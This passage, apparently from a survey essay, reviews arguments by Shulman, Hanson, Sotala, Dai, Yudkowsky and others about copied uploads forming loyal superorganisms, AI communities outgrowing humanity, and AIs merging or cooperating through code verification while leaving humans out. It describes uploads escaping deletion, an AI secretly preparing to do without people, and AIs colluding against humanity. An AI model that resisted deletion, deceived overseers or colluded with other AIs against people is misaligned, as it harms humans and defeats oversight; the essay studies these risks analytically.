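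The obstacles to merging minds are serious. Nobody knows whether a merged mind would stay sane. Merging could expose people's secrets, including those others have confided in them, and many people would see it as the end of themselves. Two minds might also discover too late that they disagree, as in Sotala and Valpola's example of two communists who merge to promote communism and then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could build a flawed mind and send it to join the group.

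Sotala and Valpola think selection could overcome reluctance to merge. A talented lawyer today can't pass on her exact skills and attitudes to any children she has, but a talented upload could fill her whole profession with copies of herself. If the best worker in a field is a tenth of a per cent better than the second best and doesn't object to being copied, every employer might choose her. In a field with five million jobs, she would then have five million copies and the second-best worker would have none. If readiness to merge gave even a small advantage at work, minds willing to do it could become the majority within a few rounds of copying.

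Mind coalescence seems the most remote of the three routes, since it requires full uploads or brain implants far beyond anything that exists. It also makes minds hard to count. If a hundred people merged so completely that they had one stream of thought, they would be a single powerful mind whose power came from cooperation.

### How copying could make a superorganism

Shulman gives the most detailed account of why copying would favour self-sacrifice. His paper is about uploads, but in a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the same reasoning to any software that could replace human workers. The abstract, Shulman (2010), compares the resulting groups to social insects and to the cells of a body.

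He starts with the fact that people work unevenly. They get tired, bored and distracted, and they do nothing useful while asleep. An upload's work would vary in the same way, but its owner could save its state when it was working best. For each short job, the owner would start a copy from the saved state, let it do the job, then delete it and use the computing power for another fresh copy.

Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. Suppose an upload leading a normal life works eight hours a day at an average of 60 per cent of its best pace. Averaged over the whole day, it works at a fifth of its best pace, so the same computation would produce five times as much work if it ran only fresh copies. Longer jobs need background knowledge that a fresh copy lacks. For these, the owner would let one copy study the material, save its state, and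 start the short-lived workers from there.

The method requires deleting uploads an enormous number of times, and an upload that wanted to live would try to escape. Shulman thinks that some people already hold views that would make them willing to be deleted. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's memories and character, and someone who agrees might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey asked about a copy that replaces the original, whereas a worker about to be deleted would have to think the same way about copies that exist alongside it.

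Other people might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her plans and commitments. Shulman adds that even a selfish upload has a reason to make its copies unselfish. If it is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, its wishes are likely to be best fulfilled if the copies also care equally about each other.

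Copying would also allow experiments that nobody could carry out on people. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the ones that learned best and delete the rest. It could also alter the brain software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more capable, and the superorganism would start the next round from the best copies.

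The peak-state trick raises output once, but gains from experiments build on each other, which makes Shulman's superorganism resemble the self-improving system in the rival scenario. If each round of experiments made the next one faster or more fruitful, the group would undergo its own intelligence explosion. Its discoveries might also leak more slowly than those in Hanson's examples. Shulman points out that some improvements might work only on the particular mind the group tested them on, so a rival with different minds would gain little from stealing them.

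### Testing for loyalty

The group could use the same methods to choose members it can trust. Every copy of a saved state starts with the same motives and loyalties. Testers could question copies at length, put them in staged situations and examine the software as it ran. No employer or spymaster has ever been able to study someone this way. Testers could offer the same person a bribe a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and the person wouldn't remember the earlier offers.

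Once a state had passed testing, the group could make as many copies of it as it liked. The remaining danger is value drift, since copies have different experiences and may come to want different things. Members would prevent this by agreeing to be deleted after a limited time, before they had changed much, and replaced with fresh copies of the tested state. A group like this could keep its agreements without courts or contracts.

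This is the most important step in Shulman's argument, and it has two weaknesses. First, members who never change can't learn. If a group wants its engineers to build on last year's work, it has to save new states, which could introduce drift and must each be tested again. Second, copies share their faults. If the tests miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, every copy has it, and a billion of them might fail or rebel at the same time. Human organisations are less united, but their members seldom all share the same hidden fault.

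Shared values may also not be easy to maintain. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman seemed to think of a mind's values as a small file that can be copied with almost no effort.

An AI that developers restart from the same saved version would avoid the problem of consent if it had no wish to survive. Experiments on groups of AI agents would have to test whether copies of existing AI systems cooperate in this way, since evidence from evolution and the psychology of soldiers cannot settle the question.

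### Why such groups might spread

A superorganism could exist and still remain a curiosity. Shulman argues that competition would make superorganisms the majority.

When a skilled upload can earn more than it costs to run, someone will make another copy. The copies compete for jobs and computers, so wages fall and the price of computing rises until an upload earns just enough to pay for its hardware. Suppose an hour of computing then costs $1 and an ordinary upload produces $1 of work in that time. A superorganism whose members produce $1.05 can offer $1.03 for the hour and still make a profit. Ordinary uploads can't pay that, so they stop running unless they have savings or someone supports them. So a 5 per cent advantage is enough to drive out the competition, and Shulman thinks the real advantage could be far larger, with output several times as high for short tasks.

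Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from research. If a company spent heavily on improving an upload and the upload then copied itself freely, wages would fall back to the cost of hardware and the company would earn little back. Patents could help, but piracy would be more tempting than with any present software, because most companies spend much more on labour than on software. Members of a superorganism would limit their own copying because each would want the group to profit.

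Laws could prevent all this within one country. Shulman doubts that they would last, because a country that banned superorganisms would fall behind those that didn't. He borrows Hanson's idea that an economy of uploads might double every few weeks. If the economy of a country without a ban doubled every four weeks, and that of an equally large neighbour with a ban doubled every five, the first would be about six times as large as the second after a year. The neighbour could drop its ban, or keep it and risk the larger country using its power to spread its values. Enforcing a ban would also be awkward, since the most reliable inspectors might be copies of a loyal upload, which could themselves form a superorganism.

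The argument applies to a very competitive world that nobody regulates effectively. Doubling times of weeks come from models of a kind of economy that has never existed. If growth were much slower, a small advantage would take much longer to matter, and governments would have time to agree on common rules. Shulman himself allows an exception for a singleton strong enough to control the competition.

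In the forum entry *Superorganism* (2012), Altair and Sotala also describe selection inside the group. In their account, if some members of a large collection of uploads were willing to sacrifice themselves for it and others weren't, the willing ones would quickly come to dominate. They imagine this leading to a superorganism of trillions that outcompetes both humans and selfish uploads. But within a group, members who accept deletion make room for members who don't, just as guards in a herd make room for cheats. The willing members come to dominate only if whoever decides which uploads to copy rewards the group's output, or if whole groups compete with each other.

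### The war example

Shulman uses an imaginary war to explain why a society of superorganisms could be more dangerous than its wealth suggests. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other completely by striking first, but the victim's retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. One power consists of superorganisms, and the other of individuals who care mainly about themselves.

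An individual who attacks has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If a peaceful life is worth 1 and life after victory is worth w, attacking is worthwhile only if 0.1 × w is greater than 1. Victory would have to make life more than ten times as good, and no victory would do that for most people. The threat of retaliation therefore deters them from attacking.

A superorganism cares about its shared aims, and its members face deletion every day anyway. Shulman describes losses in war as no worse for them than these everyday deletions. Suppose a superorganism conquers a rival power but loses 900 million of its billion members. The 100 million survivors have the same values and can use the conquered territory and resources to build more computers. If their numbers double every month, they are back to a billion in a little over three months, with no rival left.

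The example's conclusion depends on some of its details. An enemy could still deter a superorganism by threatening to destroy all of its members and saved states, or to ruin whatever it was trying to achieve. Human rulers have also started wars in which most of those who died were other people, so a country of self-interested individuals isn't always as cautious as the people in the example. And individual uploads might be less afraid than Shulman assumes if they had safe backups and regarded a restored backup as themselves.

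The example is still persuasive after these corrections. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of mass death, but most deaths among a superorganism's members would be a loss of equipment. If both powers were superorganisms, each would know that the other could accept such losses, and so would have a reason to strike first. Any humans in either country would die without a saved copy to replace them. The war could kill billions of people even if the winner had no wish to harm them.

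An attacker in this position has a major strategic advantage but perhaps not a decisive one. After losing 90 per cent of its members in a war with one rival, it may be too weak to control all the others.

### Shulman's two-sided conclusion

Despite the war example, Shulman thinks superorganisms could help humanity as well as harm it. He compares their effects on two dangers that Bostrom had described. In one, uploads with objectionable values take control of the world and keep it. In the other, nobody takes control, and competition among uploads gradually removes happiness, humour and conscious experience because minds without them work more cheaply. Superorganisms make it easier to form a singleton, which makes the first danger greater and the second smaller.

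A government that could copy a trusted mind could staff its entire army, police and civil service with the copies. It could assign an officer to every resident and replace the officers regularly so that none changed their minds. A ruler today needs the cooperation of many people who might refuse an order, but this government would not need them. It could use this power to ban weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal democratic constitution, as Shulman notes, but it could also create a permanent tyranny.

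The same ability could help rivals who don't trust each other. Suppose two countries, each governed by copies of a different mind, want to ban a dangerous technology. Each fears that the other will cheat, and neither wants foreign inspectors to learn its military secrets. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams that contain copies of both minds. They would work like this:

- The team runs inside an open-source program, which protects its members from tampering, and every member can check the information coming into it.
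- The team observes and tests people and uploads everywhere for violations of the treaty.
- Each member has its own way to raise the alarm, so one side can't silence the other.
- Messages to the outside are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them.
- After an inspection, the members go back to an earlier saved state and forget what they saw.

The last step solves a problem with human arms-control inspectors, who can't forget where the missiles are after they tour a missile base. More countries could join by adding copies of their own minds to the teams, and if enough of them did, the alliance would amount to a singleton without any country having conquered another.

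The scheme needs a program that neither side can secretly alter, and building one would be difficult because both countries have every reason to tamper with it. The teams also protect only the parties to the treaty. Two superorganisms could keep every promise to each other and agree to divide up everything that humans own. Cooperation between the powers benefits people only if at least some of those powers want humans to do well.

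Shulman thinks uploads would have strong reasons to attempt such an agreement. While they compete, any group that falls slightly behind may be unable to pay for its existence, so all feel pressure to take risks with their minds. If a software change makes workers 10 per cent more productive but sometimes alters their values, a group that refuses it may disappear. After many such changes, the population might contain nothing that earlier humans or uploads would have valued. If the competition spread into space, the colonisers might use nearly all available resources to expand faster, a possibility that Hanson called burning the cosmic commons.

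This seems to conflict with Shulman's claim that superorganisms keep their values stable. Resetting prevents drift among copies of one saved state, but the group could later choose a different state, or a group with stranger values could replace it. A superorganism can therefore be very loyal to aims that humans had no part in choosing. Altair and Sotala expect goals to drift far from human ones through such changes, and call the possible result an existential risk.

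So a lot depends on whether the minds reach an agreement before competition changes them. Shulman suggests that people should choose the first uploads carefully, test them and encourage benevolent characters, hoping they will form the superorganisms that later make the rules. He calls his paper "a very brief sketch" and doesn't estimate how likely this is to work. Careful selection takes time, so a project that skipped it could have its uploads running first.

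## The view that competition and trade hold both in check

Shulman wants people to choose the first uploads carefully because he expects their copies to cooperate well. Hanson expects uploads to find cooperation about as hard as people do, and thinks this would protect people from them. He also doubts that a single AI could take over, because he thinks a project that tries to do everything itself usually loses to one that trades with the rest of the world. The writer Magnus Vinding and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall have made similar arguments about single AIs.

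### Why uploads might not revolt

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that designing human-level AI proves so hard that people learn to copy brains first. The uploads multiply, borrow money to pay for their hardware, and fill more and more jobs. He then asked what would happen if the uploads refused to repay the loans and seized everyone else's property.

He compared this to short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people. Many groups in any society could take over by force if their members coordinated, he argued, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that once the killing starts, blond people might be next, and nobody can tell where it would end. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore advised people to let uploads live, work and trade among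 them, and warned against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property. In a footnote, he extended the advice to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

Sotala took the passage to mean that uploads are dangerous if people let them become superorganisms. The comparison with short people is weakest for copies of one mind. A plot by short people would have to recruit millions of strangers, any of whom might inform the police. If one copy of an upload would join a plot, the others probably would too, although if one would inform, so might the rest. Families of copies could also be enormous. Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. If ten billion uploads were copies of 40 people, the average family of copies would have 250 million members.

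Hanson thought some such families might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and inferred that an upload in a family of a million copies would try even harder to be different, including in its values. But this would take time, so a copy that lasts only an hour would have little chance to become different.

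Hanson's forecast is otherwise close to Shulman's. He expected selection to favour uploads who see the deletion of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, and to favour those whose choices bring their line of copies the most wealth in the long run. An upload with both traits would accept deletion for the good of its line, which is most of what a superorganism requires of its members. Hanson and Shulman therefore disagree less about whether such groups would form than about how large they would grow and whether shared values would hold them together better than contracts.

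### Does loyalty weaken as groups grow?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson points out that successful groups in both biology and human history often enforce a lot of loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. The parts of a single brain share values more closely than the members of a family or species do, and a company is more united than a nation. He suggests this is because the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, which may change their values, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Even if closer agreement were worth the resources, he argues, it would make groups only somewhat larger than they are now, not as large as a civilisation.

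This evidence comes from minds that nobody could copy. A company testing the loyalty of a million employees would have to test each one, but a group of a million copies of one saved state has to test only that state. The amount of testing therefore depends on how many different states the group uses, not on how many members it has. Shulman's plan to replace copies after a short time also leaves them little chance to adapt to local conditions. Hanson's pattern would return if the group needed many thousands of different states, each of which might have developed its own loyalties.

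Hanson also reads Shulman as arguing that one or a few superorganisms would soon run the world. Shulman is more cautious: he expects "superorganisms of one sort or another" to dominate an unregulated market, and in his account a singleton would arise mainly through treaties between them, enforced by joint inspection teams. Because the parties to such a treaty can have quite different values, Hanson's point about scale is no objection to this step, which depends on whether rivals could trust the inspectors.

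A group smaller than a whole civilisation could also be dangerous. A few hundred million united copies might be too few to control the world but could still have a major strategic advantage.

### What shared values leave unsolved

Hanson observes that people can have the same values and still coordinate badly. Suppose two lifeboat crews both want to rescue everyone from a sinking ship. If each assumes the other will go to the stern, nobody goes there. Copies of one mind might make this mistake more often than strangers, because they would reason alike. The copies would still need plans, messages and someone to assign the work.

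Shulman doesn't claim otherwise. Conflicting interests would usually prevent most of the gains he describes. In his examples, copies let themselves be replaced, and a family limits its numbers so that wages don't collapse. Shared values help with these conflicts, but they would do little for a company whose head office doesn't know what its branches are doing. Neither writer estimates how much of the waste in large organisations comes from conflicting aims and how much from ignorance, so the size of a superorganism's advantage is hard to judge.

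A group that makes all its workers from one central mind also has a problem when copies in different jobs learn different things. Hanson thinks there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in a single mind. The group could keep whichever copy does best on average, but that copy might be worse at every job than a specialist. If it worked at 80 per cent of a specialist's pace, the group would lose a fifth of its possible output. In the kind of market Shulman describes, where even a modest advantage in productivity can drive out competitors, a group that much less productive would need large gains elsewhere to survive.

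Hanson had seen a milder version of this problem in 1994. He thought a large family of copies might do badly in creative work because its members would think too much alike. In a trade like contract law, however, he thought sameness could help the family build a reputation, since a client who was happy with one copy would know what to expect from the next.

Shulman's proposal differs slightly from a single central mind, because his groups save a new state whenever a copy has studied for a long job. A group could therefore keep one state for law and another for surgery, both descended from the same person, and recover most of the specialised skill. It would not produce ideas that require one mind to know both fields, and it would have to test every new state for loyalty. A superorganism with a few hundred specialist states seems workable, but if every worker needed its own state, the group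 would have much the same trouble with loyalty as an ordinary company.

Hanson also doubts that testing can make minds much more loyal without making them worse in some other way. He argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. This is a good objection to altering minds to make them loyal, but a weaker one to choosing people who are already loyal. Even if only one person in a thousand would make a suitable member, a project could choose from eight million people, and the best of them might be nearly as able as the most able person alive.

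### Could contracts do the same work?

Hanson's main practical argument is that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman describes much more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, and more efficient farmers often displaced less efficient ones, without farmers having to share values. Uploads could go further by agreeing, before being copied, that the copy starts with a certain amount of money and ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks it would require much less selection than making uploads devoted to a superorganism.

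He adds that uploads would need property rights in any case, to stop copies of other uploads from robbing or enslaving them. Once courts and police exist, they can also settle disputes within a family of copies with little extra effort. In 1994 he suggested that lenders could discourage default by refusing to lend to any member of such a family if another had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to the family as a whole. Each copy would then have a financial reason to care how the others behaved, whatever it thought of them.

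Contracts of this kind are easier to enforce for long lives than for very short ones. The upload that signs the contract expects to carry on, but the copy that has to honour it is about to be deleted and may have changed its mind. If an employer deletes a million copies a day and only one in 10,000 tries to escape, there are still 100 escape attempts a day. Any copy that succeeds could make more copies of itself, so the employer would need guards, though fewer if the copies were loyal.

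Shulman also emphasises situations in which the law is weak, such as piracy, which Hanson had worried about too. Hanson imagined that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies enslaved "in various hidden corners", and that some uploads would prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to destroy themselves if anyone broke in. He also thought that some families might centralise decisions about copying, so that no member could copy itself on its own authority. A family could do this by contract, but it would have to be able to enforce the contract against a member who ran away, whereas Shulman's loyal copies would not want to run.

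Contracts are least useful in war, because no court can make a state honour them. Hanson wrote in 1994 that uploads had "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. Soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear death, but he saw this as another case of cheaper labour, which did not show whether attack or defence would become easier. Shulman's war example challenges this view, because two powers with identical weapons can behave very differently if one hardly minds losing 90 per cent of its members. In reply to this example, Hanson accepted that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but questioned how much value sharing it requires.

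So contracts look like a good substitute for loyalty in ordinary business where the courts work. Shulman's case is stronger in a war or after the courts have failed, and a threat to humanity would probably arise in conditions like those.

### A breakthrough or a small improvement?

In a note he added to his post, Hanson accepts part of Shulman's case. If training is expensive, all the workers doing a certain range of tasks may be copies of one intensively trained upload. They would agree on values more easily, and so could coordinate "a bit better". He sees no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

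Wei Dai, a LessWrong user, disagreed in a comment on Sotala's 2012 post, *How might a co-operative explosion happen?* His intuition was that sharing values as exactly as mind copying allows would be "a major breakthrough, and not just an incremental improvement". Sotala seems to hold a similar view, since he includes "perfect co-operation" among the advantages of digital minds.

Another reader objected that people can already copy values exactly. Many values are simple enough to write down, and legal systems and religions have done so. The difficulty is getting people to adopt them, because people tend to reject others' values as attempts at manipulation.

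A third reader doubted that written statements capture values. If someone says he prefers mulberries to blackberries, you still don't know which he would want on rye bread, or how many pints of one he would swap for a pint of the other. You would need to know much more of what is in his head to predict such choices.

Copying a whole mind would avoid both problems, because the copy has the original's values from the start and nobody has to write them down or persuade it to accept them. Copying also answers Hanson's point that the values in a large mind may be hard to separate from its other parts, since they need to be separated only if a different mind is to take them on.

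Dai's claim is therefore plausible for copies of one mind, as long as the original cares about something beyond itself. It remains an intuition, since nobody has seen such a group. Hanson's doubts about groups of many different minds remain as strong.

### Why a single AI might need society

The argument about single AIs starts from a definition of intelligence. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) examines the version Sotala found most eloquent and compelling, from Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*. Most definitions of intelligence come down to the ability to achieve goals, and Vinding points out that this ability depends on tools. Some tools are in the brain, such as the processes that recognise faces. Others are physical devices, or ideas that people learn from those around them. Most belong to the economy as a whole, and nobody could make a laptop, or even a pencil, alone.

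Vinding argues that neither thirty humans nor thirty chimpanzees would have much power over the Earth without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations. The main difference is that humans are better at accumulating information, especially through language, and this ability becomes powerful only when millions of people use it together. He concludes that an AI as clever as one person would be little more dangerous than one person. To destroy humanity, it would first have to match what human society can do, and the easiest way to do that would be to work peacefully with society.

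Much of what society knows is also hard to steal. Vinding observes that nobody has written down most of what people know how to do at work, such as turning the right knobs on an oil rig. People learn these things by trial and error, so an AI could not work them out from a few principles.

Sotala thought this argument was losing force by 2017. Unwritten knowledge is largely the ability to recognise patterns, which AI was quickly learning to do. A system from the AI company DeepMind had recently improved the efficiency of power use in Google's data centres by 15 per cent, although engineers had already worked hard to make them efficient. Sotala expected companies to install more sensors and rebuild their operations around AI to save money. After a few decades, an AI might no longer need much of the knowledge that only people have.

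Vadim Kosoy raised other objections in a comment on the post. An AI would start with everything humanity has recorded, unlike a tribe without a culture. Society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population because people take time to communicate and coordinate, so one AI might still be more capable than all of humanity. A political leader also has far more power than an average citizen, so an AI with enough charisma might cooperate with society by becoming its leader, while secretly preparing to do without people.

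Vinding's argument is therefore good evidence that a newly built AI would gain from cooperating, but not that it would have to keep cooperating.

### How trade restrains a single AI

Hall's *Engineering Utopia*, a 2008 conference paper, argues that while one AI is improving itself, the rest of the economy is improving too. The AI therefore does best to concentrate on what it is best at improving and buy what else it needs.

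An AI can gain from trading with humans even if it is better at everything. Suppose it needs one hour to write a program and two to design a motor, while a human company needs twelve hours for the program and three for the motor. Each needs one program and one motor. Working alone, the AI spends three hours and the company fifteen. If the AI writes two programs, the company designs two motors, and they trade a program for a motor, the AI spends two hours and the company six, so both save time.

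A network of trading AIs might also hold back any member that tried to break away. Another reader of Sotala's post suggested that such a network would already have made the easy discoveries, leaving a newcomer with less to gain from improving itself. The newcomer would also lose its speed advantage, because it would face other fast machines, some acting as a kind of police. But the other AIs would have to want to stop the newcomer rather than join it.

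### A takeoff of the whole community

Trade makes AIs depend on each other, but they may stop depending on people. Hall recognized this himself, and Sotala developed the point into an alternative to the single-AI scenario. In what he called a collective takeoff, AIs are at first better off trading with people, but as their community grows, they start trading only with each other.

The reason is speed. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. Waiting for another such mind to do a job might feel like an hour to it, while waiting for a human to do the same job would feel like a month and a half. In the example with the programs and motors, the AI saved an hour of work, but it would hardly accept a wait that felt like several months to do so. Once other AIs can design motors too, it will probably buy from them.

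Hall's scenario starts with AIs equal to 30,000 humans and ends a decade later with the equivalent of about 5 billion. That is growth by a factor of about 167,000, or roughly 17.3 doublings. Ten years is 120 months, so the community doubles about every seven months:

120 ÷ log₂(5,000,000,000 ÷ 30,000) ≈ 6.9

At a steady rate, the community would grow 3.3-fold each year. After five years it would equal only about 12 million people, fewer than live in some cities. It would pass 1 billion late in the ninth year, and more than two-thirds of its growth would come in the tenth year.

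A community of AIs could outgrow humanity without an intelligence explosion in which one AI leaves the others behind. Steady exponential growth corresponds to k = 1 in the growth model. At Hall's rate, a group of AIs three months ahead of its rivals would stay about 35 per cent ahead of them. Competition among the AIs could therefore work just as Hanson expects while the community as a whole outgrew humanity.

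The AIs also wouldn't have to form a superorganism. They could have different aims and trade purely for profit, as companies do. This makes the scenario harder to rule out than Shulman's, because it doesn't require copies that are willing to die for each other. It is also less clearly hostile, because a trading community has no single plan and could grow very large without harming anyone. The forum user prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, adds that Hall's scenario requires AIs that respect the law and human property, and people who recognise that AIs have rights too.

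Hall did not think people could supervise such a community as it ran. He warned that once its members were networked, a "cultural revolution" could sweep through it worldwide in minutes, so a community that had traded peacefully for years might change its aims before anyone noticed. He thought safety depended on understanding how ideas spread among AIs and finding ways to curb the worst excesses.

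Physical production would do the most to slow all this down. Sotala accepts that the advantage of speed applies only to mental work, and that an AI that needed something manufactured might as well order it from people. A third reader replied that slow factories and transport would at least rule out a takeoff in minutes or days, and might stretch it over several decades if progress depended heavily on physical experiments. Hall's own figures raise the same difficulty, because unless the programs became more efficient, the supply of computers to run them would also have to double every seven months for ten years.

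AIs have a reason to keep trading with people as long as they need human factories. Automation would gradually remove that reason. It would also weaken the protection Hanson relied on in 1994, which was to have uploads live among people, because groups that live apart are more likely to fight. But he also expected fast uploads to form communities that ran at a common high speed, some perhaps 260 times as fast as ordinary people. A community that thinks at that speed and trades mostly with itself lives apart from humans, even if its computers are in the same city.

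## The view that many AIs would end up as one

Competition among AIs protects people only while the AIs keep competing. Some writers expect capable AIs to find rivalry wasteful and negotiate to form a single bloc. If these writers are right, the difference between one system and many matters less than it seems, because people would eventually face a single power either way.

Yudkowsky holds this view. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin* with MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. It lists dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Item 34 concerns a world with 20 superintelligences that want different things. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He argues that people cannot reason reliably about the code of such minds, so people could not take part in their deals.

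He made the same claim on Twitter to Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, who had asked why a balance of power between AIs could not keep the law in force. Yudkowsky replied that there would be a balance, "but not with us in it". D'Angelo pointed out that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers can't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that many wouldn't, but said that nobody has solved the problem of building even one AI like that. By then they were arguing more about what AIs would want than about whether they would cooperate.

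*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises a similar worry about *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book whose authors hope that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The AIs might keep such checks among themselves and still treat humans as an unchecked government would.

Bostrom is more tentative. In his book's chapter on multipolar worlds, he considers how a singleton might still form after several superintelligent powers have emerged. According to a blogger's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), one power might pull ahead in a second technological leap, or the powers might unite by treaty. A treaty would let them use resources in space and avoid wars and arms races.

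### What AIs would gain by not fighting

Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. Their goals conflict, because each piece of steel can go to only one of them. Say there are 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20, and each AI has an even chance of winning. The winner gets the remaining 80, so each expects 40 from fighting. If they merge on equal terms instead, each gets 50.

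Both AIs can also gain from peace when the odds are uneven. If the paperclip AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it expects 72 units from a war and the staple AI expects 8. The paperclip AI would refuse an equal split, but both would gain from a split of 80 to 20. Whatever the odds, their expected shares from war add up to 80 units, so peace leaves another 20 to divide.

This works only if the AIs roughly agree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 units from a war, and no division of 100 units can give both that much. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once both put their chances above 62.5 per cent. Very capable AIs might judge their chances better than human governments do, but each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength while bargaining.

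Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses deals that are possible only before an intelligence explosion or early in one, while nobody knows how it will turn out. For example, while either the United States or China could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, the two might agree to divide future resources in fixed shares and install automated systems to monitor and enforce the agreement. A side that already knew it would win would have much less reason to sign.

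### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on others, since the managers and employees of a large company often pursue their own interests instead of the owners', and the resulting losses continue for as long as the merged company exists.

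Dai thought two AIs could merge by building a third whose goal was a weighted average of their own, and then transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

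Averaging two AIs' goals can leave one of them with nothing. Suppose the new AI has 100 units of resources, each of which can make one paperclip or one staple, and it values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. It gets the highest score by making only paperclips, so the staple AI gets nothing even though the two values are almost equal. The two AIs could prevent this by writing a fixed division of resources into their agreement. Averaging would also work if each extra paperclip or staple mattered less than the one before.

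Two months later Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, pointed out that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. Suppose they want to toss a coin for a prize they can't divide. A merged AI that followed standard decision theory would have no reason to prefer a coin toss to the outcome it rated higher, so it would choose that outcome. The original AIs might therefore insist on a successor that tosses the coin anyway. Both problems look solvable, but the AIs would have to set the terms of a merger carefully.

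Dai also considered minds that can't merge in this way but could alter themselves to share a combined goal, provided that someone they all trusted verified the change. He noted that this might not produce a singleton, because the last two groups would have no third party to verify the change. Today's AI systems may be closer to this case, since they have no explicit goal that anyone could extract and average. Defenders of the idea reply that such AIs could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values.

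### What each side would have to verify

A merger tempts each side to cheat, perhaps by hiding some of its assets or sabotaging the successor. The standard model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so both defect and end up with 1.

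The outcome can change if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest example, each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding one irrelevant comment to either program would make both defect.

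Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem likely to get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets them out of the circle. It says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. The argument then goes as follows:

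- Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
- If there were a proof of X, each FairBot would have its proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and X would be true.
- The FairBots' formal system can prove the previous step, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X.
- Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The result holds even if the two programs use different programming languages. An AI from one company could therefore cooperate with a very different AI from another.

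Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial and warn that the computations might take impossibly long. They write that their theorems show such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. A real AI would also have to convince its rival that it was actually running the code it had handed over.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read such programs. They collected 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. In a second experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play against each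 other and revised them after seeing the other side's code. Agents told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents.

These results make program equilibrium look less purely theoretical. But the programs were ordinary Python code, and an AI that is wrong about one program in eight would be a poor judge of a treaty its existence depended on. Today's AI systems make decisions using neural networks, which are far harder to read than such code.

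### Why people might have no part in the deal

Humans have no source code to show, and they could not check a superintelligence's code if they saw it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* applies this to Dai's merger. AIs that had learned to specify goals precisely could each verify that a successor would serve them, but humans who had not learned this couldn't tell whether it shared their values. Any of the AIs could teach humans how, but it would then have to share the gains with one more party.

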